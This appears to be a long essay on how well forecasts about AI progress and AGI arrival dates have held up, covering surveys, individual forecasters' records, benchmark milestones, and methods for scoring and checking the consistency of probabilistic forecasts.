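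Most of the 50-year predictions on record, such as Asimov's for 2014, came without probabilities. Some described later technology correctly, but they can't be used to measure calibration. Nobody appears to have graded a substantial set of probabilities for forecasts made 50 years ahead, or any for forecasts made 100 years ahead.

In 1997 Tetlock asked 34 participants how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Their forecasts have yet to be fully scored.

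| Average answer | By 2007 | By 2022 | By 2047 | By 2097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No such attack had happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores so far. A nuclear attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, because the specialists had given it the lower probability. The two groups gave nearly the same answers for 2047 and 2097, so knowing which group did better at 25 years hardly changes the forecast for those later dates.

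Tetlock and colleagues tried to estimate accuracy at longer horizons by extending the decline they had measured between 5 and 25 years. On that projection, forecasts about borders become no better than always saying 50% soon after 50 years, while specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons still beat that standard at 100 years. Three horizons are very little data for this, and always saying 50% is easy to beat when most of the events don't happen. Predicting that no border would ever change scored 0.23 at 25 years, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50% (lower is better).

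The nuclear-war forecasts will also provide little evidence about long-range accuracy, even after the last of them can be checked in 2097, because all 34 people were forecasting the same event. AGI forecasts have the same problem.

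## How well forecasts about AI have done

Forecasts about AI have missed in both directions. People who predicted human-level AI by dates that have now passed were too early, while most people who recently forecast AI's scores on hard tests predicted scores that were too low. Timing explains part of this contrast. Until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can be proven wrong only by being too early. If someone forecast that AI would solve a famous problem in the 2050s, they can be proven wrong in the 2020s only if AI solves it early, and it will take decades to find out if their forecast was too early.

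### Is AI always 20 years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database that goes back to 1950. In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would have a 30% pass rate on his test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. One prediction from 2011 was that AI would replace scientists and other professionals within a decade.

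To compare the predictions, Armstrong turned each one into a single year. He used the 50% date if there was one and the midpoint if the prediction was a range. This makes the data easy to plot but discards whatever the forecasters said about their uncertainty.

Experts' predicted dates for AGI were often 50 years apart and looked no different from those of journalists and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Research on expertise suggests that people judge well when they repeatedly face similar problems and quickly learn whether they were right, and AGI forecasters do neither.

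Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular explanations for the dates. The first, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected this explanation.

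The second is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make the work seem important but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The data gave this some support. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). If the predictions had been spread evenly over the next 50 years, about 20% would have fallen in any ten-year window. Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure weak evidence, which seems right, because the window contains both 20 and 25 and a preference for round numbers could explain much of the excess.

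Armstrong and Sotala were more troubled by the 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them made before AI research lost much of its funding in the 1980s and 1990s. Those predictions had put AI about as many years away as the newer ones did. They concluded that recent forecasters might well be making the same mistakes, and that anyone predicting when AI will arrive should be much less certain of the date.

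The advice to be less certain is sound, but the newer predictions' similarity to failed ones does not show that they are wrong. If AGI arrives in 2032, a forecaster who said "20 years" in 2012 will have been exactly right. Repeating "20 years" for decades can also be rational. Someone who thinks AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always put the median 20 years ahead. A forecaster who had held that view since 1950 would have seen three 20-year periods pass without AGI by 2010, which had a one in eight chance of happening if that view was right. That should have prompted some doubt about the 3.4% but would not have refuted it.

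Forecasts that give probabilities hold up better than single dates. Researchers surveyed participants at a 2009 AGI conference about when AI would pass a Turing test. The median answers were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Even people keen enough on AGI to attend a conference about it thought it was probably at least 30 years away.

### Shane Legg's forecast for the late 2020s

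Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, has published one of the longest-running AGI forecasts. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He had now tried to write down a full distribution, which still had a mode of 2025 and had a mean of 2028. He was 90% sure that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that when it arrived, sceptics would deny that it had.

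He argued that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle. The fastest supercomputers were on course to reach 10²⁰ operations a second before 2030, and neuroscientists were finding useful hints about how to design an AGI. He guessed that within about ten years researchers would find good enough algorithms for the hardest part, a substitute for the brain's cortex.

The first commenter, Carl Shulman, objected to the narrow range. He wrote that if people with similar ability and knowledge would give quite different dates, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed with him before he could be 90% confident. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that his sample was probably biased. Two years later he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates, assuming no global catastrophe, which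 kept the middle of his forecast but moved the far end much later.

In October 2023 Shane Legg told Dwarkesh Patel that he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and would not be surprised if it had not arrived by then, as IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* reported. He has since applied the 50% to "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* says his proposed test requires the system to pass a broad set of typical human tasks, after which teams with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. He expects full AGI, which includes exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

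In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50% by 2028, and said it was premature to claim that AGI already existed, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had (CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*). By the end of November he had raised the figure to 65%, though the Russian phrase in Inc. Russia could mean either "by 2028" or "before 2028", which matters with so little time left.

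Legg has become much more confident about the near term since 2009, although commentators often praise him for holding to one forecast for so long. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with his 2009 mode and mean gives about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. If AGI has not arrived by then, the same curve gives about a 25% chance that it arrives in the next two years, and other reasonable curves fitted to his 2009 numbers give up to about a third. His current figure is 65%, about twice the highest of these. Recent progress could justify the increase, and "minimal AGI" may also be an easier target than what he had in mind in 2009.

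His forecast has therefore not yet succeeded or failed, and by his own account AGI has not arrived. The forecast looks far better now than most people would have expected in 2009, since many other forecasters have moved towards his date, but their agreement does not confirm it.

### Milestones that have come due

Forecasters have a longer record on narrower milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews the first ESPAI survey (2016) and credits its 352 experts with foreseeing developments that most journalists and technology executives would have missed. But its author says he would be in awe of them "if not for the second survey", run by AI Impacts in 2022.

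The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament, the XPT, that have resolved so far. According to its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most. Language models did much better than forecasters had expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

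The most striking miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and the tournament's experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for gold. One point fewer would have meant silver, but even that would have been far beyond what a forecaster at 2.3% was expecting.

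Volunteers did much better over a shorter period. In an online survey that ran around the start of 2025, 413 people forecast AI's benchmark scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts were about right on two of five benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking skills. One of the fairly close forecasts was 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. It was about 6 points below the actual score first reported, 66.3%, but Epoch AI later corrected that score to 72.6%, which makes the forecast about 13 points too low.

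Todd compared forecasts from the LEAP panel and several other groups with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that almost everyone, including himself, had predicted slower progress than actually occurred. Some of the numbers below are forecasts he made as a panellist.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | XPT superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | July 2025 |
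| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Online survey 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Online survey 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most of LEAP | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above LEAP's averages | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | LEAP experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
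| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters about 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | ESPAI median about 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet validated |

Todd's figure of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 matches Epoch AI's 40.7%. He also says that most people expected AI to reach a task length of three hours by the end of 2026 and that it did so in April. But METR's result dates from May, and it passed only the public's median forecast, which the Forecasting Research Institute gives as 3 hours. It fell just short of the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts, though both will probably turn out too low.

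The two FrontierMath rows suggest that forecasts depend heavily on who makes them. Many people in the online survey answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and they expected 40% by the end of 2025. Most LEAP panellists answered later in 2025 and still expected less than 32% a year after that. The survey attracted people who follow AI closely, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. They may have been readier to believe that the rapid progress of 2024 would continue.

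Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. AI then stayed on the faster trend. He also treated every percentage point as equally hard to gain. On a benchmark where scores grow by a steady multiple, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first jump and adds two points a year will soon forecast too low. The multiple has to shrink as scores approach 100%, so assuming a steady multiple works only for the early part of the curve.

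### The mathematics forecast

The ESPAI forecast about mathematics had the longest horizon and may prove the least accurate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd cautions that formal validation could take several years.

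A second claim followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. He had produced it with the company's Claude model and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, the proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic later cut it to 76,000. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and the main ones succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, had not yet recognised the proof.

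Fourteen years earlier, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why AGI is hard to forecast. They distinguished between grind, meaning progress that comes from steady work and money, and insight, which depends on new ideas. They argued that people can schedule grind reasonably well, but that nobody would know how to estimate when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof stands, they were right that the date was hard to estimate, and it came much earlier than most AI researchers expected.

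How badly the ESPAI respondents did depends on the rest of their distributions. A forecaster with a median of 2054 and the same chance of success every year would have given about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. Both figures are low, but some of a calibrated forecaster's 4% forecasts will come true. A forecaster who had ruled out any solution before 2040 would have done much worse.

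### Forecasts that were too early

Other well-known forecasts have failed because progress, or its effects, came more slowly than predicted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only hit was the Olympiad gold medal, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on. This success rate of one in five is weak evidence about AI forecasting in general, because the site chooses the loudest predictions.

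The fourth miss came in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. The number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024.

Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake in a June 2026 interview, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes. He had not considered that cheaper scans would lead hospitals to do more of them. If AI halves the time a radiologist needs for each scan and hospitals do twice as many scans, they need the same number of radiologists. He had also based his picture of the job on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans, while other radiologists do much more.

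Townhall uses the episode to argue against regulating AI, on the grounds that even the best-placed experts get it wrong. But Hinton made two claims, and the Ledger graded only the one about jobs, which failed. Headcounts cannot settle his other claim, that AI would read scans better than radiologists by 2021, and he says AI is now taking over the narrow task he had in mind. The same distinction matters for AGI forecasts. Growing demand for scans would not delay HLMI, but machines would still have to master the parts of the job Hinton overlooked.

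Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. That correction is reasonable for predictions about the next year or two, but there is no record of how well it works for longer ones. Tripling every date would turn a 5-year AGI forecast into a 15-year one.

Events have moved slightly more slowly overall than in the scenario *AI 2027*. Todd cites an estimate of 70–90% of the scenario's pace from the AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote most of the scenario. If that continued, something set for the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

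### From test scores to AGI

AI passed its tests earlier than forecast, which is some reason to expect AGI early too. Forecasters who expected slow progress were wrong about the part of it that can be measured, so it would be odd for them to keep their AGI dates exactly where they were. How far they should move those dates depends on how much more likely the test results were if AGI is near than if it is far away.

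The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that participants in the online survey were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that their median date of 2030 for human-level AI is also about right. But participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so one year of benchmark scores doesn't show which group's timelines are better. Kokotajlo, who had very short timelines, came 41st out of 413 but overestimated progress on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills.

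Part of the problem is how people choose benchmarks. Tests are easier to run when a computer can check the answers, and AI developers can train on the same kind of question. Much ordinary work has no answers that a computer can check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* argues that the year's evidence is less decisive than it first appears, because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. Researchers have tried to measure performance on such tasks by having AI run simulated vending machines, organise live events, and manage a real café and shop, including staff and government paperwork. These experiments are closer to ordinary work than FrontierMath is, but they are few and hard to compare.

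The mathematics results are a reason not to rely too much on the objection that tests miss something important. The gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas turned out to be smaller than Todd had expected. People who raise the objection may be right about running a café, but they should name the missing ability and say when they expect AI to acquire it, because otherwise no test result could change their minds.

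Results that came sooner than forecast on several tests are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they probably have the same causes. Todd names four drivers of recent progress: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, letting models use more computing time on each answer, and software that lets them work as agents. Someone who underestimated these drivers would have made forecasts that were too low for mathematics, programming and task length alike.

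The earlier mixture of 35% for a fast world, 50% for a slow one and 15% for "never" shows how much this matters. Suppose the forecaster chose those weights before seeing five early test results, each twice as likely in the fast world as in either of the others. The results multiply the odds of the fast world by 2⁵, or 32, if they are independent, but by only 2 if they all come from one cause.

| | AGI by 2031 | AGI by 2046 |
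|---|---|---|
| Before the results | 24% | 50% |
| After, if all five have one cause | 32% | 62% |
| After, if all five are independent | 53% | 92% |

The right answer lies between the last two rows, probably closer to the second-to-last. Anyone who chose the weights in late 2026 had already seen most of these results, so adjusting the weights for them again would count them twice.

AI's economic effects have arrived more slowly than its test scores have risen, as most forecasters expected. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says the prediction that AI would improve very fast has come true, but the prediction that it would transform the world has not. He finds the lack of disruption more puzzling because AI has improved so much. The cause could be slow adoption, which would not delay HLMI. It could also be that AI still can't do enough of most jobs, which would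 delay it. We can't tell which is right from the figures on growth and employment.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report forecast AGI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the current boom and says her assumptions mostly held up, but judges her date about twenty years too late. That judgment compares her forecast with newer ones, since nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive. The gap shows that people who largely agree on how AI improves can still make forecasts decades apart, because they also have to guess how much more improvement AGI needs.

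Superforecasters have predicted AI milestones poorly, which is a reason to give their AGI dates less weight than their general reputation would suggest. 80,000 Hours also warns that their skill at forecasting near-term events may not carry over to long-term, radically new ones. The same caution applies to the people who did well on the 2025 benchmarks, since they have only one year of success so far.

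## Scoring a wide band and testing it before the event

Benchmark results are only indirect evidence about someone's AGI dates. After October 2031, anyone can also score the AGI forecast itself. A score on one event will be weak evidence, but forecasters can run other checks today.

### Three ways to score a date

The Brier score, which Tetlock and colleagues used for political forecasts, is the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives AGI a 21% chance of arriving by October 2031 will score 0.62 if it has arrived by then and 0.04 if it hasn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average over several dates. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes 21% expects a score of 0.166 from saying 21%, 0.178 from saying 10% and 0.25 from saying 50%.

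A mediocre Brier score can come from poor calibration or from forecasts that are calibrated but uninformative. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, scored 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff had made about their grants. Their average Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. They were reasonably well calibrated, but scored poorly mainly because they seldom gave much higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. One possible explanation Prieto reports is that staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

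With the future divided into bins, the log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the bin in which the event occurred. Comparing two forecasters only requires dividing one's probability for that bin by the other's. If one gave it 40% and the other 20%, the result favours the first by 2 to 1, and an onlooker who had trusted them equally should now trust the first twice as much. The log score is also proper, and it penalises false certainty heavily. A forecaster who gives 0% to the bin in which the event occurs gets an infinitely bad score.

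The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier score over every date instead of a chosen few. If *F*(*t*) is the cumulative probability at time *t*, the score is the area under

(*F*(*t*) − *A*(*t*))²,

where *A*(*t*) is 0 before AGI arrives and 1 afterwards. The result is in years, and lower is better. For someone who names a single date with certainty, it is simply the number of years by which they miss. The CRPS therefore gives credit for being close, which the log score does not. It needs a last date if the forecaster gives any probability to "never". With a never share of 10%, the area would otherwise grow by at least 0.01 a year forever after AGI arrived.

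All three scores can be used while some forecast dates are still in the future. The Brier score covers only the dates that have passed. The log score uses the total probability the forecaster gave that the event would not have happened by today. The CRPS adds up the forecast's error only through today.

Reviewers who score many milestones at once will make early forecasts look better than they are if they score every answer they already know. Suppose they review the forecasts after five years. If AI reached a milestone in year 3, the answers for 5, 20, 50 and 100 years are all known, and a forecaster who expected it early gets four good scores. If AI did not reach it, only the five-year answer is known, and the same forecaster gets one bad score. To avoid this, reviewers should score only the dates that have passed, even when they already know the answers for later ones.

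### A wide forecast against a short one

The wide forecast uses Ord's figures from earlier, which are 21%, 62%, 81% and 90% at 5, 20, 50 and 100 years. The short forecast uses the invented early forecaster's figures, which are 55%, 88%, 95% and 98% at the same dates. For the CRPS, the probabilities rise in a straight line between those dates, and the scoring stops at 100 years.

| AGI arrives in | Average Brier score, wide / short | Probability given to the right bin, wide / short | CRPS in years, wide / short |
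|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 0.20 / **0.05** | 21% / **55%** | 10.4 / **2.4** |
| Year 7 | **0.06** / 0.08 | **41%** / 33% | 8.0 / **2.4** |
| Year 40 | **0.12** / 0.27 | **19%** / 7% | **13.8** / 24.7 |

The short forecast does better on all three scores if AGI arrives in year 3, and the wide one does better if it arrives in year 40. If AGI arrives in year 7, the wide forecast does slightly better on the Brier and log scores, because the short one gave 55% to the first five years and AGI did not arrive in that time. The short forecast does much better on the CRPS, because most of its probability was only a few years off, while the wide forecast put 38% beyond year 20. The short forecast has the better CRPS for any arrival up to about year 16.

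People comparing forecasters should therefore choose the score before they know the result. Brier scores at fixed dates suit someone with a deadline, such as a funder judging whether a 20-year programme will finish before AGI. The CRPS suits someone who would plan in much the same way for 2031 as for 2033.

If AGI does not arrive, evidence for the wide forecast over the short one builds up slowly. The last column below shows the probability that an onlooker who started at 50% for each should give the wide forecast.

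| Years without AGI | Probability of this, wide | Probability of this, short | Ratio | Trust in the wide forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 79% | 45% | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 20 | 38% | 12% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 50 | 19% | 5% | 3.8 to 1 | 79% |
| 100 | 10% | 2% | 5 to 1 | 83% |

Five years without AGI is weak evidence against the short forecast, which gave that outcome 45%. "You said it would be here by now" is a fair complaint only against a forecaster who was nearly sure. If a forecaster had given AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2031, its absence then would favor the wide forecast over theirs by about 16 to 1.

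Even the arrival of AGI would provide only weak evidence for choosing between these two forecasts. If the wide forecast were exactly right, the final result would favour it by only about 1.4 to 1 on average (a geometric mean over the five bins). Reaching 20 to 1 would take about nine independent events of this kind. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that reliably distinguishing accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes on the order of 100 questions.

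A very wide band is unlikely to miss, but it earns little credit when it is right. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to AGI arriving between 5 and 15 years from now, another gives 80% to between 5 and 500 years, and AGI arrives in year 12. Both bands contain the answer. But if each forecaster spread the 80% evenly, the first gave that year about 8% and the second about 0.16%. The log score therefore favours the first, who gave the correct year about 50 times the probability. Counting how often bands contain the answer would treat the two forecasts as equal, so anyone who keeps such a count should also record how wide the bands were.

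### Revisions that nobody could have predicted

We can check a forecaster's revisions for consistency before AGI arrives. Her probability for a fixed date should already reflect what she expects to learn. If she is sure that next year she will give AGI by 2046 a 70% probability, she should give it 70% now. More generally, her current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might give later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

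A consistent forecaster's probability of AGI by a fixed date will usually fall slowly while AGI has not arrived, balanced by a small chance of a large jump. The wide forecaster gives a 21% chance of AGI by 2031 and a 62% chance by 2046. If AGI has not arrived by 2031, the 2046 figure should fall to (0.62 − 0.21)/0.79, or about 52%. If it has arrived, the figure rises to 100%. The weighted average is 0.79 × 52% + 0.21 × 100%, which is still 62%.

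Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this principle into a test that needs no knowledge of what the forecaster learned. They define two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability.
- Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the probability goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*), which is zero on average because *q* equals *p* on average.

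Augenblick and Rabin illustrate it with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two outcomes of the first toss are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

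A forecaster's initial uncertainty determines how much she should expect her forecast to move, measured as the sum of its squared changes. If she starts at 21% for AGI by 2031, she should expect a total movement of 0.21 × 0.79, or 0.166, by the time the answer is known. Suppose her next four quarterly forecasts are 30%, 18%, 28% and 20%. Her movement is already 0.039, almost a quarter of the expected total, but she is hardly any more certain than at the start, so she is probably reacting too strongly to each piece of news.

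Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, which suggests a personal habit. Nobody paid these volunteers for accuracy, and people with money at stake might be steadier. In sports betting markets, movement was close to the fall in uncertainty.

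AGI forecasters may be especially prone to this error, because most of their evidence is a steady stream of new models, benchmark scores and company announcements, few of which are decisive. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in experiments and in market data.

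The test has limits that matter for AGI. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only on records with a total movement of at least 3, which the forecaster above would take nearly 80 years to reach at her present rate. A single record can fail only for moving far too much, not for moving too little, because a long quiet period followed by the expected result is always possible. A forecaster who starts at 50% and updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.1, which is equivalent to more than 50 swings of 20 percentage points. A forecaster can also pass the test and still be inaccurate if she updates correctly from a badly mistaken starting point.

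It also detects a fault that calibration misses. A forecaster who forgets all earlier evidence and reports only what the latest piece implies can be well calibrated, with her 30% forecasts coming true 30% of the time, but her forecasts jump about without her ever becoming surer.

### Why a median drifts later

Most AGI forecasters publish a median date, which changes over time differently from the probability of AGI by a fixed date. With a constant yearly chance of AGI, the median moves one year later with each year that passes without it. The median moves faster if the forecaster is unsure of that chance. The wide forecast has its median at year 12. After five years without AGI, the median is about year 19, almost seven years later, although the forecaster has learned only that AGI has not come.

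A median that keeps moving later is therefore not in itself a sign of inconsistency, though critics often treat it as one. A median moves earlier only when the forecaster gets new evidence or reinterprets the old evidence, not just because time passes.

Augenblick and Rabin also prove that a series of revised expected values can't be tested unless the forecaster reports a variance as well. However erratic the series looks, some consistent forecaster could produce it with near certainty, because a tiny chance of an enormous value can balance any regular pattern. A list of median dates has the same weakness, and the passage of time also shifts the medians. Forecasters can make their revisions checkable by publishing probabilities for the same calendar dates each time.

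### How AGI forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has published the longest records of this kind, for its two best-known forecasters. The April 2026 dates in the table are calculated from the project's statement that both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
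| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. By January 2026 he had moved it about two and a half years later still. Passing time could account for about one of those years. He also said in November 2025 that events seemed to be running somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. In April 2026 his median moved earlier, which passing time could not explain, so the

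change needed new evidence. The AI Futures Project pointed to faster growth in task length and the sudden popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

Lifland's record allows a rough check at a fixed date. In 2021 his forecasts were close to Karnofsky's, which gave somewhat more than 10% for transformative AI by 2036. In July 2022 he gave about 20%. By December 2024 his median for AGI was 2032, so he was above 50% for 2036. A consistent forecaster who starts at 10% has at most about a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%. If that chance is *q*, the event should happen in about half of the cases that reach 50%, so *q*/2 cannot be more than 10%.

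That is mild evidence that his 2021 forecast gave too little weight to what people already knew. He says he discounted short timelines at the time because he thought they were common among people who had chosen to work on AI safety. But his milestone changed somewhat over the years, and one-in-five outcomes are not rare. His record is also a biased example, because he is well known partly for coming to expect AGI soon. Some of his revisions may not reflect new evidence about AI. He attributes part of his mid-2024 change to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

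Other forecasters moved in similar directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) charts people who had made at least two dated forecasts with some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their forecasts earlier. In 2025, the Metaculus community, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone on the chart who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart relies on rounded forecast dates, loosely matching definitions of AGI and guesses for some of the 80% ranges.

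The reversal in the chart doesn't show that these people overreact to whatever happened last. They were all responding to much the same news, so ten revisions in the same direction may amount to one piece of evidence, and the count leaves out people who saw no reason to revise. Two changes of direction in three years are also what one would expect if the news was mixed. A run of revisions in one direction over many years would be more worrying, provided it showed up in probabilities for a fixed date.

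The chart's author notes that consistent forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, but says that other people's revisions hint at where one's own forecast may go, and takes this as a reason to update now. Updating now is the right response to an expected revision, but if everyone does it, forecasters can count the same opinions several times.

Metaculus's median forecast is harder to interpret than an individual's forecast. According to 80,000 Hours, the community median for AGI was once 50 years away. By February 2026 it was 2033, with a 25% chance by 2029, and by late July it had moved slightly earlier, to October 2032. Passing time can't explain a move to an earlier date. But the people who forecast on Metaculus change, so the median can move when new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. A proper test would require the probabilities that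 the same members gave for the same date at different times.

### Questions that settle sooner

Forecasters can get evidence faster by also forecasting a question that will be answered in a year or two. Under the earlier specification, they could ask whether AI will meet the professional standard in at least 5 of 50 sampled occupations by October 2027. Suppose the short forecaster gives this 70% and the wide forecaster 40%. A yes would favour the short forecaster by 70/40, or 1.75 to 1, and a no would favour the wide forecaster by 60/30, or 2 to 1. Either way, one year of waiting on this question would distinguish the two forecasters about as well as five years of waiting for AGI.

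This only tests their AGI forecasts if the question is connected to AGI. A forecaster can state the connection in advance with two conditional probabilities. Say the wide forecaster thinks AI would pass in those five occupations with 80% probability if AGI is coming by 2031, and with 29% if it isn't. Together these give the 40% she stated:

0.21 × 80% + 0.79 × 29% = 40%.

If AI passes, her probability of AGI by 2031 should rise to 0.168/0.397, or 42%. If AI fails, it should fall to 7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal her current 21%. Someone who plans to raise her forecast after a success but leave it alone after a failure is inconsistent, and she can find this out before the result is known.

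The conditional probabilities are judgements, and people with different timelines may give the same answer to the short-term question. A benchmark result would hardly change the forecasts of the people Epoch AI describes, who expect AGI late because they distrust benchmarks. The most useful questions are ones where the two sides expect different answers and agree that the answer matters for timelines. Several questions that depend on the same cause provide little more evidence than one.

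Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* puts the chance of that at around 6%. Its author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had been more precise and had come with intermediate predictions, so that outsiders could have checked along the way whether events were on course. Anthropic gave no intermediate predictions, so the author tried to work out what would have to happen before 2027 for the prediction to be likely.

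### Predicting other forecasters

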